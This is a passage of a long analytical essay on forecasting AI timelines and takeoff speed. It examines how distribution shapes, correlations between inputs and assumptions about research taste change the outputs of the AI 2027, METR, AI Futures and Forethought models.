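Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, since ignoring it amounts to assuming that it won't transform the profession soon. They also find the advice about robust plans hard to apply without probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean treating highly capable AI as equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and these call for very different plans.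 *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply from another reader, accepts many of titotal's technical points but finds titotal much too confident about the philosophical conclusion.

This seems right, but the need to decide doesn't make a particular model informative, and a bad model can be worse than none if it makes people more confident. One commenter suggested combining many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the *AI 2027* model very little weight. Another questioned whether anyone should have a single distribution. On that view, the evidence supports only a set of distributions, and it favours one action over another only if that action has the better expected outcome under every distribution in the set.

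For the simplified model above, a modeller could allow any probability from 25% to 60% for the shortening curve instead of choosing one. The median wait would then be anywhere from 51 to 66 months. That range is more honest than a single figure of 57 months and, in this case, almost as useful. But the modeller still has to choose 25% and 60%, and the evidence for those numbers is no better than the evidence for 45%.

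### A model with eight inputs

METR's simpler model is an attempt to ask less of the evidence. Thomas Kwa, who built it, left out time horizons because they are too poorly defined to show whether doublings get easier. The model instead predicts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from effective compute E:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

The share of tasks AI can do, f, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, E. The curve is S-shaped and approaches 100% without reaching it. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Multiplying E by e^(1/v) raises f from 50% to 73%, and multiplying by the same factor again raises it to 88%. Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, so their labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A standard growth equation then determines how fast software improves.

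| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| How quickly software ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
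| Compute | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Slower automation and a higher β delay 99% automation the most, while the other inputs have modest effects. Kwa concludes that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if automation were slow and β were high.

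The model's date comes largely from the logistic curve and two growth trends, since a short calculation from these gives nearly the same date as the simulation. To go from 37.5% automation, the middle of the range for January 2026, to 99%, effective compute must be multiplied by e^(1/v) 5.1 times. With 1/v at 2.85, also the middle of its range, the natural logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 14.6. Growth in software and compute together initially multiplies effective compute by 13 each year, which adds 2.56 to that logarithm. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031, compared with the model's median of 2032.

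A commenter on METR's note found something similar after switching off software progress. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045 from growth in compute alone. Economists generally consider it crucial to let a shortage of either labour or compute hold back research, but adding this to the model delayed the date by only about two years. The commenter had no idea how to judge whether the automation curve was plausible. Kwa uses a logistic because it is the simplest curve between 0 and 1 and because, beyond the halfway point, each further unit of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

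Another commenter thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa's overall view was also less certain than the model's output, but Kwa objected to widening the ranges just to match that view, since the difference probably came from things the model left out. This is a reasonable way to keep a model simple, as long as readers don't treat its distribution as a complete forecast.

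The simpler model involves fewer judgements, but the most important one is now in its choice of curves. It gives no probability to the curve that the *AI 2027* forecast gave 45%, and it relies on a logistic curve with little direct evidence behind it. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model against data from earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### Three methods with weights

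In a comment on METR's note, a developer of the AI Futures Model doubted that measuring how much AI speeds up work would give much tighter forecasts than time horizons. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made coding speed-up their preferred way to forecast an Automated Coder. Their two objections to time horizons resemble titotal's. They said that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and that people disagree strongly about how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets.

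The AI Futures Model now estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways, based on time horizons, the coding speed-up and the leading AI company's revenue. For the revenue method, the modellers extend the past relationship between AI capabilities and revenue, then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the forecast is the weighted mixture. The coding speed-up gets the most weight.

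A simple version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the coding speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other values that the group mentioned give quite different answers:

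| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Where the number comes from | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's judgement | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | Median of the full model | 25 |
| Current speed-up is 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Current speed-up is 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR considered too low | 33 |
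| Doubling time is 3.5 months | Staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 15 |

The target is difficult to judge, but uncertainty about it matters much less in the new method than it did with time horizons. The 1.5-month and 10-year time-horizon targets in *AI 2027* are more than six doublings apart, or 28 months at 4.5 months per doubling. In the new method, raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

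Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the present, and the numbers in the table still rely on a lot of judgement. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 to 5 months partly because Lifland and another researcher felt it was longer. The full model still assumes that the speed-up accelerates as AI approaches full automation of coding, although this matters less than the corresponding assumption did for time horizons.

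Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. This is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the model's assumptions about growth in computing power and research staff. The group also acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views. Still, because the methods agree, Kokotajlo's weights hardly affect the date, whereas the 45% in *AI 2027* divided the probability between curves that gave very different answers.

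The biggest advantage of the change is that researchers can measure today's coding speed-up. METR suggests running randomised trials in which people work with and without AI, and repeating them over time to see how fast the speed-up grows. It also suggests using records of how people use coding agents on real tasks. No comparable experiment in 2025 could have shown whether 45% was the right probability for a curve that reaches infinity.

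## How shape and dependence change the chance of accelerating progress

The choice of distribution matters only if it changes the forecast. The easiest forecast to check is whether progress keeps speeding up once AI does all the research, because it depends only on r, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, so the chance of acceleration is the share of r's distribution above 1.

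Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown, and concludes that r is probably above 1.

### Five shapes for one range

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Suppose several modellers accept those numbers but prefer different shapes:

| Distribution for r | Median | Above 1 | Above 1.5 | Above 3 |
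|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% | 40% | 8% |
| Lognormal, 90% interval 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 61% | 37% | 9% |
| Normal, mean 1.2, 95th percentile 3.6 | 1.2 | 55% | 42% | 11% |
| Uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| Triangular, 0.4 to 3.6, peak at 1.2 | 1.64 | 86% | 57% | 5% |

The chance of acceleration ranges from 55% to 86% across these distributions, mostly because their medians differ. Switching from a log-uniform to a uniform distribution between the same bounds raises the chance from 58% to 81%, but it also raises the median of r by two thirds, to 2.0, which the modeller may not notice. A log-uniform distribution with a median of 2.0 and the usual factor of 3 either way gives 82%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the higher median rather than the shape.

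The triangular distribution's result depends on both its median and its shape. Its peak is at 1.2, but more of its area lies to the right of the peak than to the left, which puts the median at 1.64. A log-uniform distribution with that median would give a 73% chance of accelerating progress. The triangle gives a chance 13 points higher because it has very little probability near its corners, which makes low values of r unlikely. A modeller who asks an expert for the lowest, most likely and highest values and then fits a triangle therefore forecasts acceleration much more confidently than one who treats the middle answer as a median.

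The three distributions with a median of 1.2 give chances of accelerating progress that differ by only six percentage points. Each has half its probability above 1.2, so the difference comes entirely from the probability between 1 and 1.2, which is 8% for the log-uniform, 11% for the lognormal and 5% for the normal. Shape would matter more if the median were further from the threshold of 1. It also matters more for extreme values. For example, the lognormal gives a 4% chance that r is above 4, while the log-uniform gives no chance.

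The normal distribution makes r negative in about a fifth of draws, which is a worse problem than its tails. A negative r would mean that more research makes software worse. Counting these draws as runs without acceleration leaves the chance of acceleration at 55%. Discarding them and drawing again raises that chance to 70% and the median r to 1.58. If a program put the negative values into Forethought's formula, these impossible draws would become the fastest takeoffs in the simulation, and about 76% of runs would appear to accelerate. In that formula, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures the returns to parallel labour, and a negative r makes this ratio smaller than any positive r can. With p = 0.3, each doubling takes 54% as long as the last at r = −0.5, compared with 86% at r = 3.6.

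How a modeller handles bad draws can change the forecast by more than the choice between a lognormal and a log-uniform distribution. This is a good practical reason to avoid a normal distribution for r, whatever its theoretical merits.

Errors in the data have a similar effect to a careless change of bounds. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Since r is a ratio of two growth rates, an error in the growth rate of software changes r by the same percentage. If a modeller assumed a doubling time of 8 months and the true figure was 14, the median of r should have been 0.69 instead of 1.2, and the chance of acceleration would fall from 58% to 33%. If the true figure was 5 months, the median should have been 1.9 and the chance about 80%. Changing the shape while keeping the median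 fixed has a much smaller effect in every case in the table.

### A similar threshold for research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also has a threshold between accelerating and slowing progress, but it concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments. Faster coding raises that rate only until the company runs short of computing power. After that, acceleration has to come from better taste.

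Suppose each doubling of effective compute multiplies AI's research taste by 2^m, and β is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If training compute stays constant and only taste improves research, each doubling of software multiplies software's growth rate by 2^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The modellers call this a "taste-only singularity", and the ratio m/β corresponds to r.

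With Lifland's inputs, 38% of runs crossed this threshold, 20 percentage points below the figure from Davidson and Houlden's distribution. That gap is far bigger than the one between distributions with different shapes but the same median. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Davidson and Houlden start from trends in efficiency, and their equation lets extra AI labour keep helping however scarce computing power becomes. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour eventually stops helping much. The gap may therefore come partly from the models' structure and partly from their inputs, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the two. METR's smaller model can't be used to separate them, because it treats research taste and software engineering as one skill and forecasts only how soon AI automates research.

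Runs that cross the line don't always have a fast takeoff, either. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of getting there in less than three. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. On these figures, at least 12% of runs crossed the line and still took more than a year, while at least 5% took less than three years without crossing it. Computing power keeps growing in this model, so a company can reach a fixed target even if better taste alone wouldn't keep progress accelerating.

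Lifland then raised the two chances to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. The second increase, 17 points, is again much larger than the effect of changing the distribution's shape while holding the median fixed.

### Slow takeoffs just above the line

Progress accelerates in a run with r = 1.01 but not in one with r = 0.99, though the two look the same for a long time. Because runs with r just above 1 take so long to speed up noticeably, the growth equation produces a very long tail of slow takeoffs, even when the distribution for r has hard bounds.

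To see why, leave out the effective limits on software and keep r constant. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, q = 2^(p(1/r − 1)), and when r is above 1 the infinitely many doublings add up to

total time = first doubling time / (1 − q)

At Davidson and Houlden's medians, the first doubling takes 3/8 = 0.375 months and p is 0.3. The next table compares the total time with the time for the first 24 doublings, the software progress they equate with three years of AI progress.

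| r | First 24 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 6.2 months | 11 months |
| 1.1 | 7.3 months | 20 months |
| 1.01 | 8.8 months | 182 months |
| 1 | 9 months | no finite total |
| 0.8 | 17 months | no finite total |
| 0.6 | 68 months | no finite total |
| 0.4 | 152 years | no finite total |

The highest value of r is nine times the lowest, but the slowest time for 24 doublings is about 700 times the fastest. Most of this spread comes from values of r below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last and the delays compound. Doubling the initial speed-up would halve every time in the table and leave the ratio between slowest and fastest unchanged.

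When r is just above 1, the complete series of doublings takes roughly 1.8/(r − 1) months, so halving the distance between r and 1 doubles the time. If r has a positive density c near 1, the runs with r between 1 + ε and 1 + δ contribute about 1.8c × ln(δ/ε) to the mean, and this contribution grows without limit as ε shrinks towards zero. The mean total time is therefore infinite, even if the modeller leaves out every run that doesn't accelerate. This holds whether r has a uniform, lognormal, log-uniform or normal distribution, since all of them have positive density at 1. Only a distribution that thins out to nothing near 1 would avoid the problem, and nobody has a reason to believe in a gap there.

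For the log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, with the speed-up and p at their medians, the accelerating runs take a median of 4 months in total. About 13% of them take more than a year, 1.2% more than ten years and 0.12% more than a century. The probability of a run exceeding a given length falls by a factor of about ten for each tenfold increase in that length, so runs lasting 10 to 100 years add about as much to the mean as runs lasting 100 to 1,000 years. Even when the program works correctly, the average for accelerating runs would typically rise from about 16 months in a simulation of 10,000 runs to about 22 months in a simulation of a million.

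Climate scientists have a well-known version of this problem. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, started from the standard formula for the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air:

warming = warming without feedback / (1 − f)

Here f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. Without feedback, the warming would be about 1.2°C. If f is 0.65, the warming is 3.4°C. Lowering f by 0.13 gives 2.5°C, but raising it by 0.13 gives 5.5°C, so a symmetric bell curve for f produces a lopsided distribution for warming, with a long tail of very high values. Roe and Baker concluded that learning more about the individual feedbacks would do fairly little to rule out extreme warming.

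The mathematics is the same, since both formulas divide by a quantity that can come close to zero, but two differences matter for takeoff. In the climate case, stronger feedback produces the extreme outcomes, while the longest takeoff times come from feedback that is barely strong enough to accelerate progress. The climate distribution also puts little probability near f = 1, where the formula divides by zero, because its standard deviation is 0.13 and that value is 2.7 standard deviations above the middle. The corresponding value for takeoff, r = 1, is close to the middle of Davidson and Houlden's distribution, so the takeoff tail is heavier.

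Narrowing the uncertainty about r can, counterintuitively, make some extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose new evidence confirms the median of 1.2 and narrows the range from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 1.5. The density at 1 then goes up, and the share of all runs with an acceleration that takes more than ten years to run its course rises from 0.7% to 1.9%. Narrowing the range eliminates these long accelerations only once the range excludes 1.

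Published models avoid infinite averages by imposing a cut-off. In Forethought's model, r falls to zero at the effective limits, so no run accelerates forever. The takeoff times reported for Davidson's 2023 model cover only runs that reached full automation by 2100, which leaves out 11% of them. Even so, the mean time from 20% to full automation was 5.1 years, compared with a median of 2.9, and 1% of the remaining runs took 28 years or more. The excluded runs probably included many of the slowest takeoffs, so the mean partly reflects the choice of 2100 as the cut-off.

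With finite targets, the average is finite when r has a positive lower bound, although the tail is still long (152 years at r = 0.4). A lognormal has no such bound. As r approaches zero, the 24th doubling takes longer by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/r, and the mean becomes infinite again. Choosing a lognormal instead of a log-uniform therefore makes the average infinite, although it hardly changes the chance of acceleration.

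### Inputs that move together

So far only r has varied. A simulation draws several inputs at once, so the modeller has to decide whether a high draw for one should make a high draw for another more likely.

Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently because their best evidence is about r itself. In an appendix, they consider instead drawing λ, α (labour's share) and β and calculating r and p from them, which would make r and p tend to rise and fall together. They only tentatively prefer independent draws and accept that a more sophisticated approach is possible.

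The chance of acceleration is the same under either method if r keeps the same distribution, because p doesn't appear in the condition r > 1. The link affects only the pace. Since r = p/β, the exponent p(1/r − 1) equals β − p. If β is known to be 0.25, then p must be 0.25r, so the two rise and fall together. At r = 2.4, p is then 0.6 instead of its median of 0.3, and the first 24 doublings take 1.7 months instead of 3.1. At r = 0.6, p is 0.15, and they take 22 months instead of 68. Linking r and p therefore makes accelerating runs faster and slowing runs less slow. But with the median speed-up, the run at r = 2.4 finishes well within a year with or without the link, and the run at r = 0.6 takes longer than a year in both cases, so the link barely changes the share of runs that pass a one-year test.

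The appendix doesn't discuss a link between p and the initial speed-up, which may be stronger. One of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the speed-up comes from the growth equation, which makes it 30^α × 30^p. With λ at 0.6, their lowest value of p, 0.15, requires α = 0.25 and implies a speed-up of 3.9. The median, 0.3, implies 15, and the highest value, 0.6, implies 231. Evidence about r doesn't justify ignoring this link. Their other estimates come from surveys and a list of specific gains, which weakens the link, but if labour matters a lot for research, the initial speed-up and p should probably both be higher. Runs that start fast would then also change pace faster, and the outcomes would spread out more.

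**Returns and limits.** The estimate of r also depends on the distance to the effective limits, because Davidson and Houlden used that distance to calculate it. Their last adjustment lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2. They assumed that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls steadily as software approaches them, which lowers r by 0.17 per order of magnitude. They also assumed that software advances about three orders of magnitude before AI takes over research. If the limits are only 6 orders of magnitude away, the same reasoning lowers r by 0.85, to a median of 0.85. If they are 16 away, it lowers r by about 0.3, to 1.38. The chance of acceleration would then be 43% with near limits and 65% with distant ones.

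The program nevertheless draws the two inputs independently. This most affects the estimated chance of larger amounts of progress, because they need both a high r and distant limits. With independent draws, 20% of runs meet Finnveden's rule of thumb for ten years of progress in one year (limits at least 11 years away and r at least 1.5). Adjusting r to the distance in the way just described raises the share to about 22%. It would be 28% with a correlation of 0.5, and 40% if the two inputs always rose and fell together.

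Correlated draws are easy to program. The computer draws two correlated numbers from a bell curve, finds the percentile of each, and uses the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. Each input keeps exactly the distribution the modeller chose, but the correlation changes how often extreme values coincide. Both inputs are in their top quarter in 6% of draws with no correlation, 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and 25% with a perfect correlation.

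Davidson correlated the inputs in his 2023 model. He strongly correlated the growth of investment in different areas of AI, since a world that spends heavily on chips will probably spend heavily on software too. He gave a medium correlation to the compute needed for full automation and the gap between 20% and full automation, because both are large if the most demanding tasks need an unusually compute-intensive kind of training. The third important correlation, also medium, made investment grow faster in futures with low training requirements, because spending starts from a smaller base.

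All three correlations make inputs that speed up takeoff more likely to occur together, and do the same for inputs that slow it down, so both very fast and very slow takeoffs become more common. Davidson thought he had probably made the correlations too strong and so exaggerated the extreme outcomes, although he noted that his bounded distributions had the opposite effect. It is hard to say which error was larger. Correlations are even harder to judge than ranges, because few experts have experience estimating them and there is only one history of AI to check them against.

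Discarding draws that contradict the facts also creates dependence between inputs. Davidson rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which removed many draws with a low training requirement and a large gap. These two inputs would have been correlated in the remaining draws even if he had sampled them independently.

### Which choices matter most

A simplified version of Forethought's model allows a direct comparison of the choices. It keeps r constant during each run, fixes p at 0.3, ignores the limits, and draws the initial speed-up from the usual log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32. A run counts as three years of AI progress in the first year if its first 24 doublings take less than 12 months. The chance of this is 59%, close to the full model's 57%.

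| Change to the stripped-down model | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance of three years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% |
| **Shape:** lognormal r | 61% | 61% |
| **Shape:** normal r, negative draws counted as failures | 55% | 54% |
| **Width:** r within a factor of 1.5 of its median | 72% | 70% |
| **Width:** r within a factor of 10 of its median | 54% | 54% |
| **Centre:** median r of 0.85 | 43% | 43% |
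| **Centre:** median r of 1.7 | 74% | 75% |
| **Dependence:** r and speed-up rise together | 58% | 59% |
| **Dependence:** r rises as speed-up falls | 58% | 71% |

The median of r affects the chance of acceleration most. A median of 1.7 is a reasonable alternative to 1.2, since Davidson and Houlden had it before their last adjustment, and 0.85 is proportionally as far below 1.2 as 1.7 is above it. The distribution's width matters second most. Narrowing it makes the forecast more confident, while widening it pulls the chance towards 50%, because the gap between 1 and 1.2 is small relative to a wide range. Extreme uncertainty about r therefore implies a forecast close to even odds, whatever the distribution's shape.

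Dependence between r and the speed-up doesn't change the first column and has an uneven effect on the second. If the two rise together, the runs that fail to accelerate are mostly ones that would have failed anyway. If they move in opposite directions, a high speed-up allows progress to accelerate in many runs where r is a little below 1. At r = 0.8, for instance, the speed-up has to be at least 11.6, and with a perfect negative correlation it is 13.3. Perfect correlations are unrealistic, and a positive correlation seems more plausible here than a negative one.

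The order changes for ten years of progress. With the median of r fixed, Finnveden's rule gives 18% for a lognormal, 20% for a log-uniform and 21% for a normal, so shape still has little effect. But a moderate correlation between r and the limits adds eight percentage points, about as much as Davidson's rerun with more distant limits. Finnveden also found that setting the initial speed-up high or low moved the ten-year result by only 5 to 10 points. Rare outcomes need several favourable inputs at once, so they depend much more on whether those inputs are correlated.

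Published rankings of inputs point the same way about the centre and width, although they don't test shape or dependence. Davidson moved each input of his 2023 model from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the ones that changed takeoff speed the most:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation.
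3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold up research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, called it "superficial". An important limitation is that the ranking doesn't show how much of an input's rank comes from the model's sensitivity to it and how much from the width of its range. The first input had an enormous range, but its centre also mattered. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 calculations, using 2020 algorithms, in a separate rerun, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. The median date of full automation became almost ten years earlier, moving from 2043 to 2033.

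The third-place ranking is surprising because Davidson and Houlden later called the closely related input p the least important of their four. The difference probably comes from where each model starts. The 2023 model follows research effort as it grows from human levels, so the returns to extra effort affect the whole takeoff. The 2025 model starts after AI has multiplied the workforce, and its initial speed-up already includes most of that effect. An input's rank can therefore depend heavily on how the modeller divides effects between inputs.

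In the AI Futures Model, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. This is expected because that input largely determines m, and therefore whether a run crosses the threshold for accelerating progress. The speed of research with unlimited coding labour is also influential, mostly because the modellers are so unsure of it: their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.

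Changing one input at a time is also misleading when inputs are correlated. If low training requirements usually come with fast-growing investment, changing the first while holding the second fixed produces a scenario that the modeller considers unlikely. The standard alternative, which divides the variance of the result among the inputs, assumes that they are independent, so it must be modified to handle Davidson's correlations. A simpler check is to run the simulation with and without the correlations and publish both results. Davidson suspected that his correlations had exaggerated the tails, and this comparison would have shown by how much.

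## Whether research ability can be treated as normally distributed

In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. To forecast that, the modellers use a bell curve which, unlike those discussed so far, describes how human researchers differ from one another. They then extend the curve to AI that is better than any human researcher. Critics doubt that a curve describing people is of much use for forecasting AI that far above human level.

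### From a percentile to a research speed-up

The model starts with an AI's rank among human researchers. An AI better than everyone alive would have no meaningful rank, so AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited population of researchers, as if from parallel Earths, produced by the same process as a company's research staff. The model then uses a standard normal curve to convert the AI's percentile in this population into standard deviations from the median. On that curve, the top 16% of researchers are at least 1 standard deviation above the median, and the top 0.1% are at least 3.09 above it.

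The next step turns standard deviations into taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats as the value a researcher gets from each experiment they choose. The median researcher has a taste of 1. The "median to top multiplier", M, is the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, and the model assumes that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor:

taste = M^(s/3.09)

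where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. In December 2025 M was 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplied taste by 1.53. Ability is normal in this model, which makes taste lognormal.

If the company keeps running experiments at the same rate, doubling its research taste doubles the speed of progress. AI raises the company's taste gradually, because it replaces only the researchers it outperforms and the company's taste is the average over whoever is doing the research.

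A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected to the averaging because a company's best researchers also set the direction for everyone else. Estimates made for *AI 2027* support the objection. In them, a staff of only top researchers is worth 6.25 times an all-median staff but only 2.5 times the actual staff, so the actual staff is worth 2.5 times an all-median one. If ability were lognormal, with the top researcher at 6.25 times the median, the average would be only 1.2 times the median. The modellers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

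The "taste slope" is how many standard deviations AI gains for a fixed amount of growth in effective compute. The unit matters when comparing forecasts. With Lifland's median inputs in December, each doubling of effective compute multiplied taste by 2^0.248. That works out at 0.41 standard deviations per doubling, or 1.35 per order of magnitude. His slope of 2.1 therefore seems to cover about 1.6 orders of magnitude, which is roughly a year of recent progress in this model. (It puts GPT-5 four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier.)

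In August 2026 the forecasters gave these medians. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that the slope's unit hasn't changed:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Median to top multiplier | Gain in taste per standard deviation | Gain in taste per tenfold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.53 times | 1.8 times |
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 1.57 times | 1.9 times |
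| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.61 times | 2.3 times |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | about 4 | 1.57 times | 2.4 times |

These seemingly small differences can determine whether better taste alone makes progress accelerate. If ideas get harder to find at the December median rate, this happens when the figure in the last column is above 2.07. Lifland's median is just below 2.07, and the other two medians are above it.

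### The evidence for the slope

The modellers first estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Lifland raised both of his numbers in August because of a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, which also influenced Halstead. Kokotajlo did not change his numbers because his slope was already higher. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on tasks whose answers can be checked.

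Anthropic's TASTE test gave a very different result. In it, a model picks the better of two research proposals, and the test compares its choice with researchers' scores. Human experts got 77% right. Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than chance, and every other model, including Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, but that doesn't explain the gap between the experts and the models.

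The two tests probably measure different skills. P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, while TASTE relies on researchers' opinions of proposals, and those opinions differ. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time. A company choosing its next experiment needs some of both skills. Until researchers know which test better predicts useful research, they can't place today's AI on the human curve with any confidence. At Lifland's slope, misplacing today's AI by two standard deviations equals about ten months of progress.

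### What the bell curve assumes

The model ranks researchers and converts each rank to the matching value on a normal curve, so human ability is normally distributed by definition, however the researchers' results are spread. The model could still be wrong in assuming that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by a constant, or that AI gains a constant number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

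Davidson makes the first of these assumptions too. A reader of his paper with Houlden suggested that the best AI researchers might soon make advances that no number of humans working in parallel could match. Davidson replied with an example in which one extra standard deviation of ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same effect as tripling the number of researchers. He assumes that each further standard deviation does the same. At that rate, the one-in-a-thousand researcher is 3.5 times as good as the median, which is close to the AI Futures Model's figure.

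Davidson was less sure how quickly AI gains ability. His median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research four times as fast. When he recalculated this from a survey of researchers and a separate estimate of how ability grows with compute, he got a factor of 2.2, in line with the table above. He took the gap as a sign that he might have given too much weight to smarter researchers.

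### Many small causes

The argument for a normal distribution is that ability has many small causes, such as thousands of genetic differences, teachers and lucky encounters, and the sum of many small independent effects is roughly normal. Test designers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the shape of their distribution isn't good evidence for this.

Research success may depend more on the product of several factors than on their sum. William Shockley made this argument in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), after finding that publication rates at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories were roughly lognormal. He reasoned that publishing a paper takes eight steps, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a result and writing it up. Someone 50% better at every step would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).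 His argument counts against a normal distribution for output, but it supports the AI Futures Model, which also treats ability as normally distributed and results as lognormal.

Other studies have found heavier tails. Alfred Lotka's *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926) counted the papers of 6,891 chemists and 1,325 physicists, and found that the number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², which is a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of output divides the number of people who reach it by the same factor, whereas under a lognormal that factor grows with each doubling.

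Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis (2012) collected 198 samples for *The Best and the Rest*, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They compared only a power law and a normal distribution, and the power law fitted better in 94% of the samples. Harry Joo, Aguinis and Kyle Bradley (2017) tested more distributions on 229 samples in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. Distributions with tails that eventually fall off exponentially, which is faster than a power law, fitted best in 75% of those samples.

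The results of programmer studies also depend on what researchers measure. *Open Source Software Development and Lotka's Law* (Newby, Greenberg and Jones, 2003) found that Lotka's pattern described the number of contributions per author in two large catalogues of open-source software. But when programmers do the same task, the differences are much smaller. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) compared working times in 61 groups from various experiments and found that a typical programmer in the slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as one in the fastest quarter. If speeds are lognormal, the one-in-a-thousand programmer works 2.5 to 4.4 times as fast as the median programmer, a range that includes the AI Futures Model's multiplier for research taste.

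Total output is a poor measure of taste because it also reflects how long people work, how much funding and help they get, and luck. Early success leads people to work longer and brings them more funding and help, which stretches the upper tail of output even if ability doesn't change. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate ability from luck in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*. They modelled the citations to each paper by 2,887 physicists as a constant for the physicist multiplied by a random factor for the paper. Both were roughly lognormal, but luck varied much more. One standard deviation of luck multiplied citations by about 2.6, compared with 1.6 for the physicist. On those figures, the one-in-a-thousand physicist is again about four times the median. The physicist's constant is closer to what the model calls taste than a count of papers is,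 though citations aren't the same as useful AI research.

### The one-in-a-million researcher

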